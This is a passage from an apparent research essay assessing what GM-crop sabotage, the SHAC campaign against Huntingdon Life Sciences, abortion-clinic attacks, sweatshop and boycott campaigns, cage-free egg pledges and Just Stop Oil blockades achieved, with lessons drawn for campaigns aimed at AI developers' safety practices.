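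Researchers who cancelled GM projects mostly gave reasons other than sabotage. In a European Commission survey, 39% of companies and public institutes had cancelled GM research in the previous four years, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission calls on EU Member States to intensify efforts in life sciences*. The reasons they gave most often were the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that about 22% of respondents named legal uncertainty as the main reason. If both percentages have the same base and each respondent gave one main reason, all other reasons, including vandalism, account for the remaining 17 points. But some respondents who feared an attack may have answered "low public acceptance", so the survey doesn't rule out an effect from sabotage.

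France offers a better test, because the attacks there continued while the law still allowed planting. According to *The history of GM crops in Italy*, French farmers grew about 493 hectares of GM maize in 2005 and 21,200 hectares in 2007, a 43-fold increase, although activists vandalised many fields. Planting might have grown faster without the attacks. It ended because the government suspended the crop in 2008, and in 2014 France banned the cultivation of all GM crops.

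Sabotage was probably more effective against research than against farming, because a researcher who loses a trial may lose years of work, while a farmer who loses one field can still harvest others. Many of the British attacks were covert, which suggests that the saboteurs cared more about making research expensive than about publicity. In 2012, guarding one wheat trial at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research centre, added at least £180,000 to its cost. Fear of protest also kept researchers in the Netherlands from running field trials, according to *The history of GM crops in Italy*, even though the Dutch government generally favoured GM technology.

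### Food scares, shoppers and governments

The food scares came before most of the sabotage and reached far more people. *GMO case in France* argues that the first American GM soya arrived at the worst possible time, because mad cow disease had just made the public distrust food. The disease had shown that officials could be wrong when they said a food was safe, though it had nothing to do with genetic modification. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

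Britain had a further scare in February 1999, when newspapers took up a scientist's claim that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society, the national academy of science, later judged the study flawed, but the supermarkets had already acted. Friends of the Earth had also been leafleting their customers. The supermarkets could give way easily because they could buy ordinary soya and maize, and GM ingredients had given shoppers almost no benefit.

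The shops' decision not to stock GM food outlasted the moratorium. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* notes that the EU has authorised more than 60 GM crops for import as food or animal feed, yet grocery shelves in most countries hold almost no food labelled as GM. Consumers' refusal to buy it, or retailers' expectation that they would refuse, explains this well. Sabotage can't explain it, because saboteurs had no way to stop a shop from stocking an imported product.

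The moratorium also depended on EU decision-making, which allowed a handful of governments to block an approval for everyone. Green parties and other opponents of GM crops held office in several countries. Sabotage may have helped by keeping the subject in the news, but governments were also responding to a nervous public, supermarkets backing away from GM food, and sympathetic ministers. They would quite possibly have stopped approvals even if nobody had sabotaged a trial. Because the EU is a single case and so much changed in three years, the contribution of sabotage can't be quantified.

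### Destroying safety tests

Most of the vandalised public trials on Kuntz's list were field tests designed to assess safety. By vandalising them, activists who believed that GM plants might harm wildlife destroyed some of the evidence that could have shown that harm.

British field trials did produce such evidence. In 1999 the government began funding farm-scale trials to test how growing GM crops would affect weeds and insects, and the industry agreed not to plant commercially in the meantime. Greenpeace activists damaged the maize at one site in Norfolk that July. They argued in court that they had acted to protect neighbouring property, and a jury acquitted all 28 defendants of criminal damage. (Kaufmyn's similar argument failed in San Francisco.) Enough sites survived for the researchers to report results in 2003. Fields of GM beet and rapeseed had fewer weeds and insects than conventional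 fields, mainly because of the weedkillers farmers used on them, while fields of GM maize had more. The government then opposed growing the beet and rapeseed and approved the maize with conditions, but the company that owned the maize withdrew it.

Rothamsted scientists also went ahead with their trial of wheat engineered to give off a chemical that alarms aphids, despite a public campaign to "decontaminate" it. In *How to eat an idea*, a researcher there recalls how disturbing the threat was and describes lab tests in which the plants repelled the insects. The plants did not repel aphids in the field, which nobody would have learned if the campaigners had succeeded.

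Involving the public didn't protect researchers either. Scientists in Colmar, in eastern France, ran a trial of GM grapevines guided by a group that included opponents of GM crops. *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond* reports that 65 activists, only one of them a winegrower, uprooted the vines in August 2010. It was the second time someone had destroyed the trial. The researchers had given opponents a say in how they worked, which is more than most AI developers have offered their critics, but the activists wanted no trial at all.

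### How protest moved German drug companies' investments

Protesters in Germany had already changed what some companies built, without using sabotage. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) covers six German drug companies from 1980 to 1990, when a movement close to the Green Party opposed genetic engineering. The dispute was about medicines, such as insulin made by altered bacteria, rather than crops. The researchers interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists, and also used 295 newspaper articles, television debates and company documents.

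By most measures the movement failed. It didn't disrupt the companies' operations, start a consumer boycott or win over their employees, and a 1990 German law allowed most of what activists had opposed. But in 1988 the board of Hoechst, one of the earliest companies in the field, decided to make its future biotechnology investments abroad, and its $37 million plant in Frankfurt stood idle. Bayer set up production in California, and BASF put its main biotechnology research centre near Boston.

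Weber and colleagues found two reasons. First, executives who promoted biotechnology lost standing among their colleagues, and scientists became uneasy about how others saw their work. A former head of research recalled that some of his staff didn't tell their children what they worked on, because teachers would criticise them. Second, activists created uncertainty by using public hearings, formal objections and lawsuits to delay permits. Hoechst waited four years or more in Frankfurt for an approval similar to one that Boehringer Mannheim got in Bavaria within months. One executive's rule of thumb was that launching a drug a year late cut its total return by 30%, while overspending on development by half cut it by only 10%.

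The companies responded differently because their boards saw different alternatives to biotechnology. Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim made mostly medicines, and their executives thought they had no future without it. Hoechst, Bayer and BASF also made chemicals, so a wary executive could always propose a safer investment elsewhere in the company. Weber and colleagues criticise research, such as Luders's 2006 study, that treats an organisation as one actor with fixed interests. They argue that a protest can settle an argument executives are already having, even if the company as a whole would lose by giving way.

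Six companies are too few to prove this. Activists targeted the diversified companies most, and the two Boehringer companies were far from the movement's strongholds, so their locations may have mattered more than their boards. The study is still a good reason to look beyond laws and sales. However, it describes investments that moved or stalled, rather than companies that adopted stricter safety procedures because of the protests.

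### What the GM precedent suggests for AI

Campaigners for an AI pause can take some encouragement from the GM case. Governments halted a profitable technology within about three years of the public turning against it, although the industry was rich and no GM food had caused a disaster. The protests were often small but got a lot of press coverage. AI campaigners can also point to real incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, whereas opponents of GM food had to rely on fears raised by an unrelated cattle disease.

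The differences between GM food and AI are at least as important as the similarities. European shoppers gave up almost nothing by refusing GM food, but refusing AI would mean hundreds of millions of people giving up chatbots they use. Governments see AI, unlike GM maize, as a source of military power. No small group of states can veto the release of an American AI model, and a campaign for a pause has few allies in office who could impose one.

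Sabotage would probably also harm an AI safety movement more than it harmed opponents of GM crops. Environmental groups had few supporters inside Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, so they lost little by antagonising its staff. But many people who worry about AI work for its developers, and they would have reason to avoid anyone associated with the cause if they or their colleagues felt threatened.

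The GM case also shows that a campaign can succeed without being right. The broad scientific consensus is that approved GM foods are as safe to eat as conventional ones. If so, Europe's refusal of them was an impressive political victory but did little for consumers' health.

### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for client companies. It had laboratories in eastern England and New Jersey. In November 1999, Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) began a campaign to close the company. SHAC pressured the banks, insurers, shareholders and customers that Huntingdon needed, on the theory that they would give in more easily than Huntingdon itself.

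Luders's model explains why this worked for a while. The concession cost for Huntingdon was its whole business, but for a bank it was only the fees from one modest client, and the bank's disruption cost could include vandalism and harassment of its staff. Most of the campaign's supporters protested lawfully, but others made threats and damaged property, and attackers beat Huntingdon's managing director in February 2001.

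The Royal Bank of Scotland stopped lending to Huntingdon in early 2001. Stephens, an American investment firm, took over the debt and later pulled out too. Brokers stopped trading Huntingdon's shares, the insurance broker Marsh dropped the company, and its auditor, Deloitte & Touche, resigned. In September 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of Huntingdon's parent company on the morning trading was due to begin.

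Huntingdon survived largely because the British government replaced services that private firms had withdrawn. The Bank of England gave the company an account in 2001, and the government later arranged insurance. Its customers were harder to drive away than its banks, since regulators required animal tests before a new drug could go on sale and few laboratories could do the work at that scale. The parent company finally listed its shares on an American stock exchange in December 2006. Huntingdon later merged with another research company and took the name Envigo in 2015, a year after SHAC closed down.

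Animal research in Britain did not shrink either. The number of procedures that scientists began on animals rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to 4.1 million in 2013, mostly because they were breeding more genetically altered mice. But Cambridge University abandoned a planned primate laboratory in 2004, partly because of the cost of security. That same year, Oxford University lost the contractor building its new animal laboratory, and work resumed 16 months later.

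The convictions came late in the campaign. In March 2006 a jury in New Jersey convicted six activists and SHAC's American branch of conspiring to break a 1992 law that protected businesses using animals. The activists' prison sentences ranged from one to six years. In January 2009 a British court sentenced seven people to between four and 11 years in prison for conspiracy to blackmail.

Britain's Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 made it a specific offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to harm an animal research organisation by using crimes or threats to interfere with its contracts. The American Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006 extended a 1992 law protecting animal businesses to cover people and companies connected with them, such as suppliers. Civil liberties groups objected that the American law was vague enough to discourage lawful protest.

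It isn't clear how much these laws achieved. The most serious attacks in Britain became rarer after 2007, but by then the police had arrested most of SHAC's leaders, and prosecutors convicted them of blackmail, a much older offence. The American convictions also came before the 2006 law. The lasting result for other campaigners was that legislators treated pressure on a company's suppliers as a separate threat, and lawful activists also had to work under the new rules.

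Huntingdon changed its treatment of animals before SHAC existed, in response to a journalist's evidence and a regulator's threat. In March 1997 British television broadcast undercover footage of the company's workers hitting and shaking beagles, and a court convicted two of the men of cruelty. In July the government told the company that it would lose its licence unless it met a list of conditions by the end of November, and the company met them.

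There is no good public evidence that SHAC's campaign brought further improvements. Huntingdon had no reason to expect that kinder handling or fewer tests would end the attacks, because SHAC wanted the company to close. Managers also had to spend money and attention on keeping a bank account. In 2004 Britain set up a national centre to find alternatives to animal tests and reduce suffering. The campaign may have made the government more willing to act on animal welfare in general, but the centre followed a House of Lords committee inquiry, and welfare groups had lawfully campaigned for such measures for decades.

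### The effect of attacks on American abortion clinics

Between 1973 and 2003, opponents of abortion carried out more than 300 acts of extreme violence against American providers, including arson, bombings, chemical attacks and murders. *Aftershocks* (Jacobson and Royer, 2010) estimated how this violence affected women's decisions and the supply of abortions.

The study combined three sets of records. Federal investigators and the National Abortion Federation, which represents providers, supplied the dates and places of attacks. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, had counted abortions and providers in each county in most years from 1974 to 2000. Government birth records showed monthly births by the mother's county of residence. About 14% of the 1,043 counties with a provider experienced an attack, and the main analysis covers 140 attacked counties.

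A simple comparison of attacked counties with others gives an absurd answer. Activists chose places with busy clinics, and the abortion rate in attacked counties was about four times that in the rest, so violence seems to go with more providers. Jacobson and Royer instead compared each county with itself before and after its first attack, and compared that change with the change elsewhere, a form of difference-in-differences. In simplified form, their equation is

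abortion rate = county's usual level + national level that year + trend around the attack + β × after

"After" is 1 in the years following a county's first attack and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of the attack. The full version also adjusts for incomes, employment and state abortion laws.

| Outcome in attacked counties | Average before | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
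| Providers outside hospitals, per 100,000 women aged 15–44 | 4.19 | −0.51 (−12%) | 0.25 |
| All abortions, per 1,000 women aged 15–44 | 38.18 | −3.22 (−8%) | 1.45 |
| Abortions outside hospitals, per 1,000 women aged 15–44 | 32.70 | −3.50 (−11%) | 1.46 |

The fall in abortions is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from about 0.4 to 6.1 fewer abortions per 1,000 women.

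The number of medium-sized providers, which performed 400 to 999 abortions a year, fell by about 30%, while the number of the largest ones barely changed. Jacobson and Royer suggest that large clinics, many of them part of national chains, could afford repairs and guards. The effect was no bigger where the damage was more expensive, so fear probably contributed along with the loss of buildings. In counties where someone murdered or tried to murder a provider, the number of providers outside hospitals fell by more than three-quarters, but this estimate is based on only three cases.

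### Patients who went elsewhere

Many women who avoided an attacked county had an abortion in another one. When Jacobson and Royer added neighbouring counties within 50 miles to the calculation, the rate outside hospitals fell by 3.85 per 1,000 women in attacked counties and rose by 2.47 in the neighbouring ones, after an adjustment for population. The neighbours therefore made up

2.47 / 3.85 ≈ 64%

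of the loss. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true figure could be 100%.

Birth records provide a separate check because they show where a mother lives, however far she travels. If an attack stopped women from having abortions, births should rise seven to 11 months later. Births rose by about 1% in those five months and then returned to their usual trend. This increase amounts to just under 6,000 extra births across the 140 counties, where there were 45,650 to 69,760 fewer abortions in the year after an attack. By this measure, extra births account for only 8% to 13% of the drop in abortions.

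Women with fewer alternatives were more likely to have to continue a pregnancy. Births rose by 1.3% to 1.4% in counties that had few or a moderate number of providers before the attack, but didn't rise in counties that had the most providers.

The attacks affected local abortion rates for much longer than they affected births. Rates in attacked counties stayed below their expected level for years, and Jacobson and Royer's estimates are similar whether they use a window of seven or 15 years on either side of the attack. So the violence permanently moved some services out of the attacked counties but prevented relatively few abortions.

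### Why the clinic evidence is stronger

Jacobson and Royer compared 140 counties that had attacks with hundreds of others, using outcome data that other people had collected for different purposes. Effects are harder to isolate in the other two cases, because the GM moratorium happened once, during several food scares, and Huntingdon was a single company. Studies of AI developers face a similar problem because there are so few companies to compare.

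The clinic study also allows more checks. The results are similar when Jacobson and Royer use only counties with a comparable risk of attack, or only counties where a clinic was attacked at some point. Local newspapers did not write more about abortion just before the attacks, which makes it less likely that a general shift in local opinion caused both the violence and the fall in abortions. Births also rose exactly when they would be expected to if the attacks had prevented abortions, given the length of a pregnancy.

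The method assumes that the timing of an attack is unrelated to other causes of change, but activists may have struck where abortion services were expanding. Econometricians have since shown that regressions like this one can give misleading estimates when attacks happen in different years and their effects grow or fade, although having many counties that never suffered an attack reduces that problem. Most importantly, the method removes any effect shared by the whole country. If a murder in Florida led doctors in every state to stop performing abortions, all counties would change together and β would not capture the effect.

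In 1994 Congress passed the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act (FACE), largely because a doctor, David Gunn, had been murdered in Florida the year before, according to Smith College's *Now & Then*. FACE forbids the use of force, threats or physical obstruction to stop people from providing or obtaining reproductive health care. It therefore also restricts blockades, which many protesters consider peaceful.

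The effect of a law like the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances (FACE) Act depends on its enforcement. In 2025 President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the act, and the Department of Justice said it would use the act to protect abortion clinics only in "extraordinary circumstances", according to the National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report*.

### Less of an activity, or better safeguards

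Sabotage and intimidation reduced or moved some activities in all three industries. European scientists ran fewer GM trials, Huntingdon's parent company moved its stock listing to the United States, and women travelled to other counties for abortions. These changes did not require researchers, laboratories or doctors to adopt better safeguards. Similarly, an AI developer that moved its work to a more remote site after an attack would still test its models the same way.

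People who think an activity is wrong in itself want less of it. An opponent of abortion or animal testing would count every cancelled procedure as a gain, and someone who wants frontier AI development to stop could count a delayed model as one too. The distinction between reducing an activity and making it safer matters most to people who expect the activity to continue and want to reduce its risks.

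Better safeguards came from people who could set conditions and check them. The British government could revoke Huntingdon's licence and keep GM beet out of commercial fields until it had seen trial results. In each case the organisation knew what it had to do and could expect to continue if it did. Attackers who want an activity to end can't credibly promise to let it continue, as the researchers in Colmar found.

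The EU's stricter rules on labelling and traceability are a partial exception. Sabotage played some part in the conflict that led to them, and if it helped keep GM crops on the political agenda, it contributed to the rules. But governments wrote the rules to reassure consumers, and lawful campaigns, food scares and supermarkets' retreat from GM food had given them ample reason to do so.

Intimidation can also discourage disclosure, which makes up much of an AI developer's safety policy. Jacobson and Royer had to consider that frightened clinics might stop reporting how many abortions they performed. PauseAI asked Google to name the outsiders who test its models. If those testers had reason to fear an attack, Google would have a reasonable argument for keeping their names secret.

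## Campaigns against consumer brands: wages, boycotts and cage-free eggs

The best statistical evidence that peaceful pressure changes companies comes from campaigns against consumer brands. Activists have targeted hundreds of these companies, so researchers can compare them with similar companies that nobody targeted. The evidence is strongest for a campaign about pay, where the concession was fairly cheap and the government was already measuring the results.

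### Pay in Indonesian factories

In the 1990s, activists accused Nike, Reebok and Adidas of selling goods made in sweatshops, and aimed much of their criticism at the brands' contractors in Indonesia. Harrison and Scorse's *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010) compared wage growth in foreign-owned and exporting firms before and after the campaigns began, using the industries and regions that activists had targeted, and found large real wage gains. An earlier version, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), includes figures that illustrate the comparison.

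The main rival explanation was the minimum wage, which the Indonesian government doubled in real terms in response to a US threat to withdraw tariff privileges over workers' rights. The minimum applied to every manufacturer, but activists concentrated on textiles, footwear and clothing. So Harrison and Scorse compared unskilled workers' pay in those three industries with pay at foreign-owned or exporting plants in other industries, from 1990 to 1996.

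They estimated that the higher minimum wage raised unskilled pay by 25%, and that pay in the targeted industries rose by a further 10 to 20%. The simplified table sets 1990 pay at 100, uses the upper estimate and leaves out everything else that affected wages.

| Foreign-owned or exporting plants | 1990 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Other industries | 100 | 125 |
| Textiles, footwear and clothing | 100 | 150 |

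Because the estimates are percentages, the difference-in-differences is a ratio:

(150 / 100) / (125 / 100) = 1.20

The campaigns therefore raised pay by 20%. This is less than the difference between 50% and 25% because the campaigns' gain came on top of wages that the law had already raised. With the lower estimate, pay in the targeted industries would have reached 137.5. A year later, Harrison and Scorse estimated a larger effect from the minimum wage, 35%, but still credited the campaigns with about 20%.

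Harrison and Scorse found that the activism did not reduce unskilled employment, although critics of such campaigns usually object that they put poor people out of work. The higher minimum wage did reduce it, by as much as 10 percentage points. Targeted plants were more likely to close, but hiring at the surviving plants made up for the lost jobs. The 2010 article also found lower profits and investment, and that the extra closures were among smaller plants. Timing probably helped the workers. Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the conditions of workers?*, noted that demand for Indonesian shoes and clothes was growing, so factories could pay more and still expand.

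The comparison alone can't separate the campaigns' effect from anything else that raised pay only in the targeted industries. Harrison and Scorse adjusted for changes in output, technology, productivity and exchange rates, and the result held. They also looked at the districts where the famous brands' contractors had their factories, which more closely matched where the campaigns applied pressure.

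The activists' gains included better compliance with existing minimum wage law. In the mid-1980s about three-quarters of Indonesian plants paid production workers an average wage above the legal minimum, but by 1999 only about half did. Harrison and Scorse write that international pressure made a number of companies more careful about complying. Refusing to pay a legal minimum is hard to defend, so this demand was easier to win than a new standard would have been.

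The study ends in 1996, so it is unclear how long the gains lasted. Nike now says that workers at its main suppliers earn nearly double the local minimum wage on average. But roughly 100 workers in three regions of Indonesia told The Oregonian and ProPublica that they earned the minimum or slightly more, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### Factory safety in Bangladesh

A later campaign sought safer factories rather than higher pay. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Under pressure from activists, Western brands set up two programmes to inspect factories for fire and building hazards. One, the Accord, was legally binding on the brands that signed it.

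*Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, a study published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, estimates that the response left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017 than it would otherwise have had. The study compares Bangladesh with a synthetic control, which combines data from other countries to approximate Bangladesh without the disaster. The percentages are relative to that control, so they don't mean that employment fell by more than a quarter.

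If the estimate is right, the safety improvements were expensive. But the campaign coincided with the Rana Plaza disaster, so some buyers might have left Bangladesh even if nobody had protested. Some closures may also have been intended, since a factory that inspectors find can't be made safe ought to close. The Indonesian result came from a growing industry and a modest pay rise, and this study is a reason not to assume that it applies to every concession.

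### What protests do to share prices

Investors' reactions are one way to detect what a protest costs a company. The sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule did an event study of 342 protests against American companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. They calculated abnormal stock returns for all the protests, then without those that coincided with other major company news, such as a merger or an earnings announcement.

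| Days around the protest | All 342 protests | 274 without other major news |
|---|---|---|
| 20 before to 5 after | −1.03% | −0.40% |
| 5 before to 5 after | −0.49% | −0.24% |
| 1 before to the day itself | −0.27% | −0.30% |

King and Soule report all six falls as statistically significant, but three of their test statistics (1.84, 1.90 and 1.93) are just below 1.96, the usual threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The average effect is probably real, but it is small. Most of the headline 1% also disappears once the other company news is removed.

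Returns varied widely between protests. In the longest window, they were about four percentage points lower for protests over labour issues than for other protests, and about five and a half points lower for protests over consumer issues. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the *New York Times* was associated with a further fall of a tenth of a point. The number of protesters, the number of organisations involved and whether there was a boycott made no significant difference. This suggests that investors cared more about who was unhappy, and how many people would read about it, than about how many people protested.

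The longest window begins 20 days before the protest because news of a protest can leak. It may therefore include the scandal that provoked the protest, in which case the shares would have fallen anyway. King and Soule didn't measure whether companies changed their policies, which can take years. In one of their examples, the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel announced in January 1991 that it would not employ gay people. Its shares fell 26% below their expected return that month, with no sign of lower sales, but it didn't formally ban such discrimination until 2002, after shareholders had voted for the change.

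### Which boycotted companies gave in

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, used newspaper reports of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 to study why some companies met the boycotters' demands and others didn't. According to a summary of the article, companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already suffered and their sales were falling.

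Boycotts work mainly through reputation. Shoppers rarely change their habits for long, even when they agree with the cause, so few boycotts do much damage to sales. When the Earth Island Institute organised a boycott of StarKist tuna over the killing of dolphins, its director thought the brand's owner, Heinz, could not bear to be known for slaughtering dolphins while it sold itself as healthy and caring. He didn't claim that the boycott would noticeably reduce revenue. In 1990 Heinz agreed to stop buying tuna caught in ways that harmed dolphins.

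King compared boycotted companies with one another, so his study can't show how many would have changed their policies without a boycott. Newspapers also miss the most obscure boycotts, and reporters may prefer to cover those that already look likely to win. If so, publicity would appear to have more effect than it does.

These boycotts also took place when boycotts were less common. In 2017 King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that activists on both sides of politics were targeting so many companies that each boycott might get less attention, and that a company might do better to "wait it out".

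A boycott can also weaken a company's political support. Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* describes research showing that politicians return a significantly larger share of a company's campaign contributions after a boycott. That could matter to AI developers, which lobby over the laws that will govern them.

### Companies that answer with good deeds

Many companies respond to a boycott by drawing attention to something else, such as their charity or environmental work. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted press releases advertising these and other contributions to society in 221 cases where activists boycotted a large listed company between 1990 and 2005. They matched each boycotted company with one that nobody was boycotting and that had a similar size, reputation and record of such announcements. They then compared the six months before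 the boycott with the six months after it.

| Average number of announcements | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycotted companies | 2.42 | 3.37 | +0.95 |
| Matched companies | 2.61 | 2.41 | −0.20 |
| Difference | | | +1.15 |

(The 2.41 is calculated from the averages that McDonnell and King report for the boycotted companies and for the two groups together.) Boycotted companies therefore put out about one more announcement than expected. McDonnell and King's main estimate, which adjusts for each company's other press releases, is an increase of about 58%. The increase was larger for boycotts that got more newspaper coverage.

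After a boycott, the companies advertised their good works more often, but none of these announcements mentioned the boycott. They were no more likely than before to announce a donation, or to announce a bigger one.

Most of the matched companies were in other industries, so an industry-wide trend could have affected the result, although a check on 50 cases with matches from the same industry gave a similar result. The study also doesn't show that publicity replaced concessions, because a company can do both. An AI developer would be doing much the same as these companies if it responded to a campaign about its testing by announcing a grant for medical research.

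### Cage-free eggs

Cage-free campaigns are a better test of whether companies keep their promises, because the promises have deadlines. Most American hens used to live in battery cages, which give each bird less floor space than a sheet of letter paper. Groups such as the Humane League asked companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a particular year.

The campaigns escalated in steps. A group usually started with a private request and, if the company refused, warned it of a public campaign. Petitions and criticism on social media came next, then advertisements and pickets. The group stopped when the company published a pledge. Managers therefore had a reason to settle early and could believe that settling would end the campaign.

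In early 2015 three large catering contractors, Sodexo, Aramark and Compass, pledged within weeks of one another to switch to cage-free eggs. McDonald's, which used about two billion eggs a year in the United States, followed in September, giving itself ten years to switch. Walmart and most of the other big American grocers had joined by the end of 2016. Each pledge made the next one easier, since farmers had more reason to build cage-free barns and companies no longer had to fear that their rivals would keep buying cheaper eggs. Campaigners then took the method abroad through a coalition called the Open Wing Alliance, and companies around the world have made more than 2,000 pledges.

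According to the alliance's reports, companies had kept about nine in ten of the pledges due by the middle of the decade. That is a high rate for promises that companies could break without legal penalty. But the campaigners calculated the figure themselves and relied heavily on what companies reported, so it is not an independent audit.

The share of pledges kept also counts companies rather than eggs. In a hypothetical example, nine small companies buy one million eggs each and keep their cage-free pledges, while a supermarket chain that buys 91 million breaks its pledge. Companies have then kept 90% of the pledges, but only 9% of the eggs have switched to cage-free.

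At the end of 2024 about 40% of American hens lived outside cages, up from less than 10% in 2015. The Department of Agriculture had estimated that roughly 70% of hens would have to be cage-free for companies to keep all their pledges, most of which fell due by the end of 2025 or soon after. McDonald's met its pledge in early 2024, well ahead of schedule. Kroger, one of the largest grocers, replaced its original target in 2022 with one of about 70% by 2030. Walmart had made its pledge subject to supply, price and customer demand from the beginning.

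Not all of the change is due to the pledges. Voters in Massachusetts in 2016 and California in 2018 approved laws against selling eggs from caged hens, and other states followed, so some companies kept their promises partly because the law required it. Bird flu has killed tens of millions of laying hens since 2022, which made it harder for some buyers to keep their pledges and gave others an excuse not to. Still, McDonald's and the caterers made their pledges before either vote, and it is hard to explain why so many companies chose the same obscure reform within two years unless the campaigns had a large effect.

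### Why a date helps

A promise to use only cage-free eggs by the end of 2025 has a deadline, unlike a promise to "work towards" better treatment of hens, so anyone can check on 1 January 2026 whether the company has kept it. If it hasn't, campaigners have a simple story for the press and can resume the campaign. They can also ask in 2022 what share of the company's eggs is already cage-free, and so find out early if it is falling behind.

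A distant deadline is risky because the executive who makes the promise may have retired by the time it falls due. It also makes it easier for the company to agree, since it can spread the expense over years. Campaigners accepted that tradeoff for cage-free eggs. Nine or ten years would be far too long for AI, where Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy in less than three years.

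AI developers have made a few promises of this kind. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. Ten months after the deadline, METR could list six signatories that had published nothing, without having to judge whether any framework was good. Anthropic's former promise to pause was more important, but it had no date, and the company decided whether its own safeguards were adequate. Some of its newer safety goals have target dates.

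A pledge's wording has to be as clear as its date. Some egg pledges cover whole eggs but not the liquid egg used in cakes and sauces. PauseAI asked Google to define "deployment" for a similar reason.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

The campaigns that won policy changes tended to have four advantages: customers could easily buy elsewhere, the public knew the brand, the company could afford the concession, and outsiders could check whether the company had carried it out. Campaigns against some AI developers would have more of these advantages than campaigns against others. The table uses OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, as an example of a consumer-facing developer, and Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses, as an example of a business-facing one.

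| Condition | Cage-free eggs | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable product | Yes | Yes for most individuals | Less so for businesses that have built software on Claude |
| Visible brand | McDonald's yes, caterers hardly | Yes | Less among the public, but well known to clients and recruits |
| Affordable concession | Usually | Test reports yes, a halt to training no | The same |
| Outside check | Partial, through purchase records and farm certification | Embedded evaluators promised | Embedded evaluators at work, on terms the company accepted |

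Boycotting ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal was easier because users could quickly switch to Claude. But switching helps only if a rival offers what the campaign wants. Shoppers who objected to cages could buy cage-free eggs, while someone who thinks every leading developer should pause has no better supplier to switch to. McDonald's could also meet the demand by changing its own suppliers, whereas OpenAI has to do the safety work itself because it can't buy a safer frontier model from someone else and sell it as ChatGPT.

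A well-known brand makes a developer easier to embarrass, and based on King's findings, a developer that has already lost users and goodwill should be more likely to concede. OpenAI fitted that description fairly well in early March 2026, when it changed its contract within three days. Google and Meta are at least as well known, but few people choose a search engine or a social network because of how its owner tests AI models.

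Campaigns can also put pressure on developers that sell mainly to businesses, as they did on caterers. Few diners could have named Aramark, but students and staff could complain to the universities and large employers that hired it, and those clients could take their contracts elsewhere. Business-facing developers also depend on a limited number of large clients, and a bank may have its own reasons to want proof that a model is safe. Large clients can also push for looser policies, as the Pentagon did when it wanted fewer restrictions on Claude.

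What a campaign demands matters more than what kind of customers the firm has. Harrison and Scorse describe a firm's choice much as Luders's cost model does. The firm complies if the expected penalty per worker exceeds the raise each worker would get. To take invented numbers, if a campaign threatens to cost a factory owner with 5,000 workers $1 million, any raise below $200 each is worth granting. Asking an AI developer to issue a test report on time is a similarly modest demand.

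The clothing industry's main lesson for the AI industry is about outside checks. After the sweatshop scandals, brands adopted codes of conduct and paid auditors to inspect their suppliers. Labour researchers have largely concluded that this system failed, because abuses remained common in the factories it covered. Harrison and Scorse could measure a real improvement because they used the government's factory census, which existed for other purposes and didn't depend on the brands. Embedded evaluators will work inside the AI companies they examine and rely on those companies for access. Their value as a check on a developer's pledge will depend on whether they can publish findings the developer dislikes without being removed.

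## Climate blockades and public opinion

Campaigns against consumer brands mostly put pressure on the company itself, whereas disruptive protesters often hope to change public opinion, which would then change the law or a company's policy. Most research tests only whether protest changes public opinion. Much of the evidence comes from climate protest, especially by Just Stop Oil, a British group founded in 2022 that blocked roads and interrupted sports events to demand an end to new oil and gas licences.

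### Surveys before and after the M25 blockade

From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists blockaded the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, knew the dates in advance and had YouGov survey a nationally representative sample of 1,741 people on 4 November. YouGov surveyed 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November.

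The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the average support score rose from 4.35 to 4.41. Support grew more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Each extra point of increase in awareness was associated with a further 0.09-point increase in support (standard error 0.03). Social Change Lab interprets this as a positive radical flank effect, in which Friends of the Earth seemed reasonable compared with the Just Stop Oil protesters on motorway gantries.

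If so, the effect was tiny. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points, so even if the relationship is entirely causal, the extra awareness accounts for

0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points

of the 0.06-point rise, or about a third. The rest has some other explanation, unless the blockade also swayed people whose awareness of the group didn't change.

Average support for climate policies rose further, from 4.28 to 4.49. One of the policies in the questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, was Just Stop Oil's own demand that the government stop granting new licences. But support did not rise more among the people whose awareness had risen most. The relationship was slightly negative and not statistically significant (−0.05, p = 0.19). People who knew more about Just Stop Oil were also no more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth.

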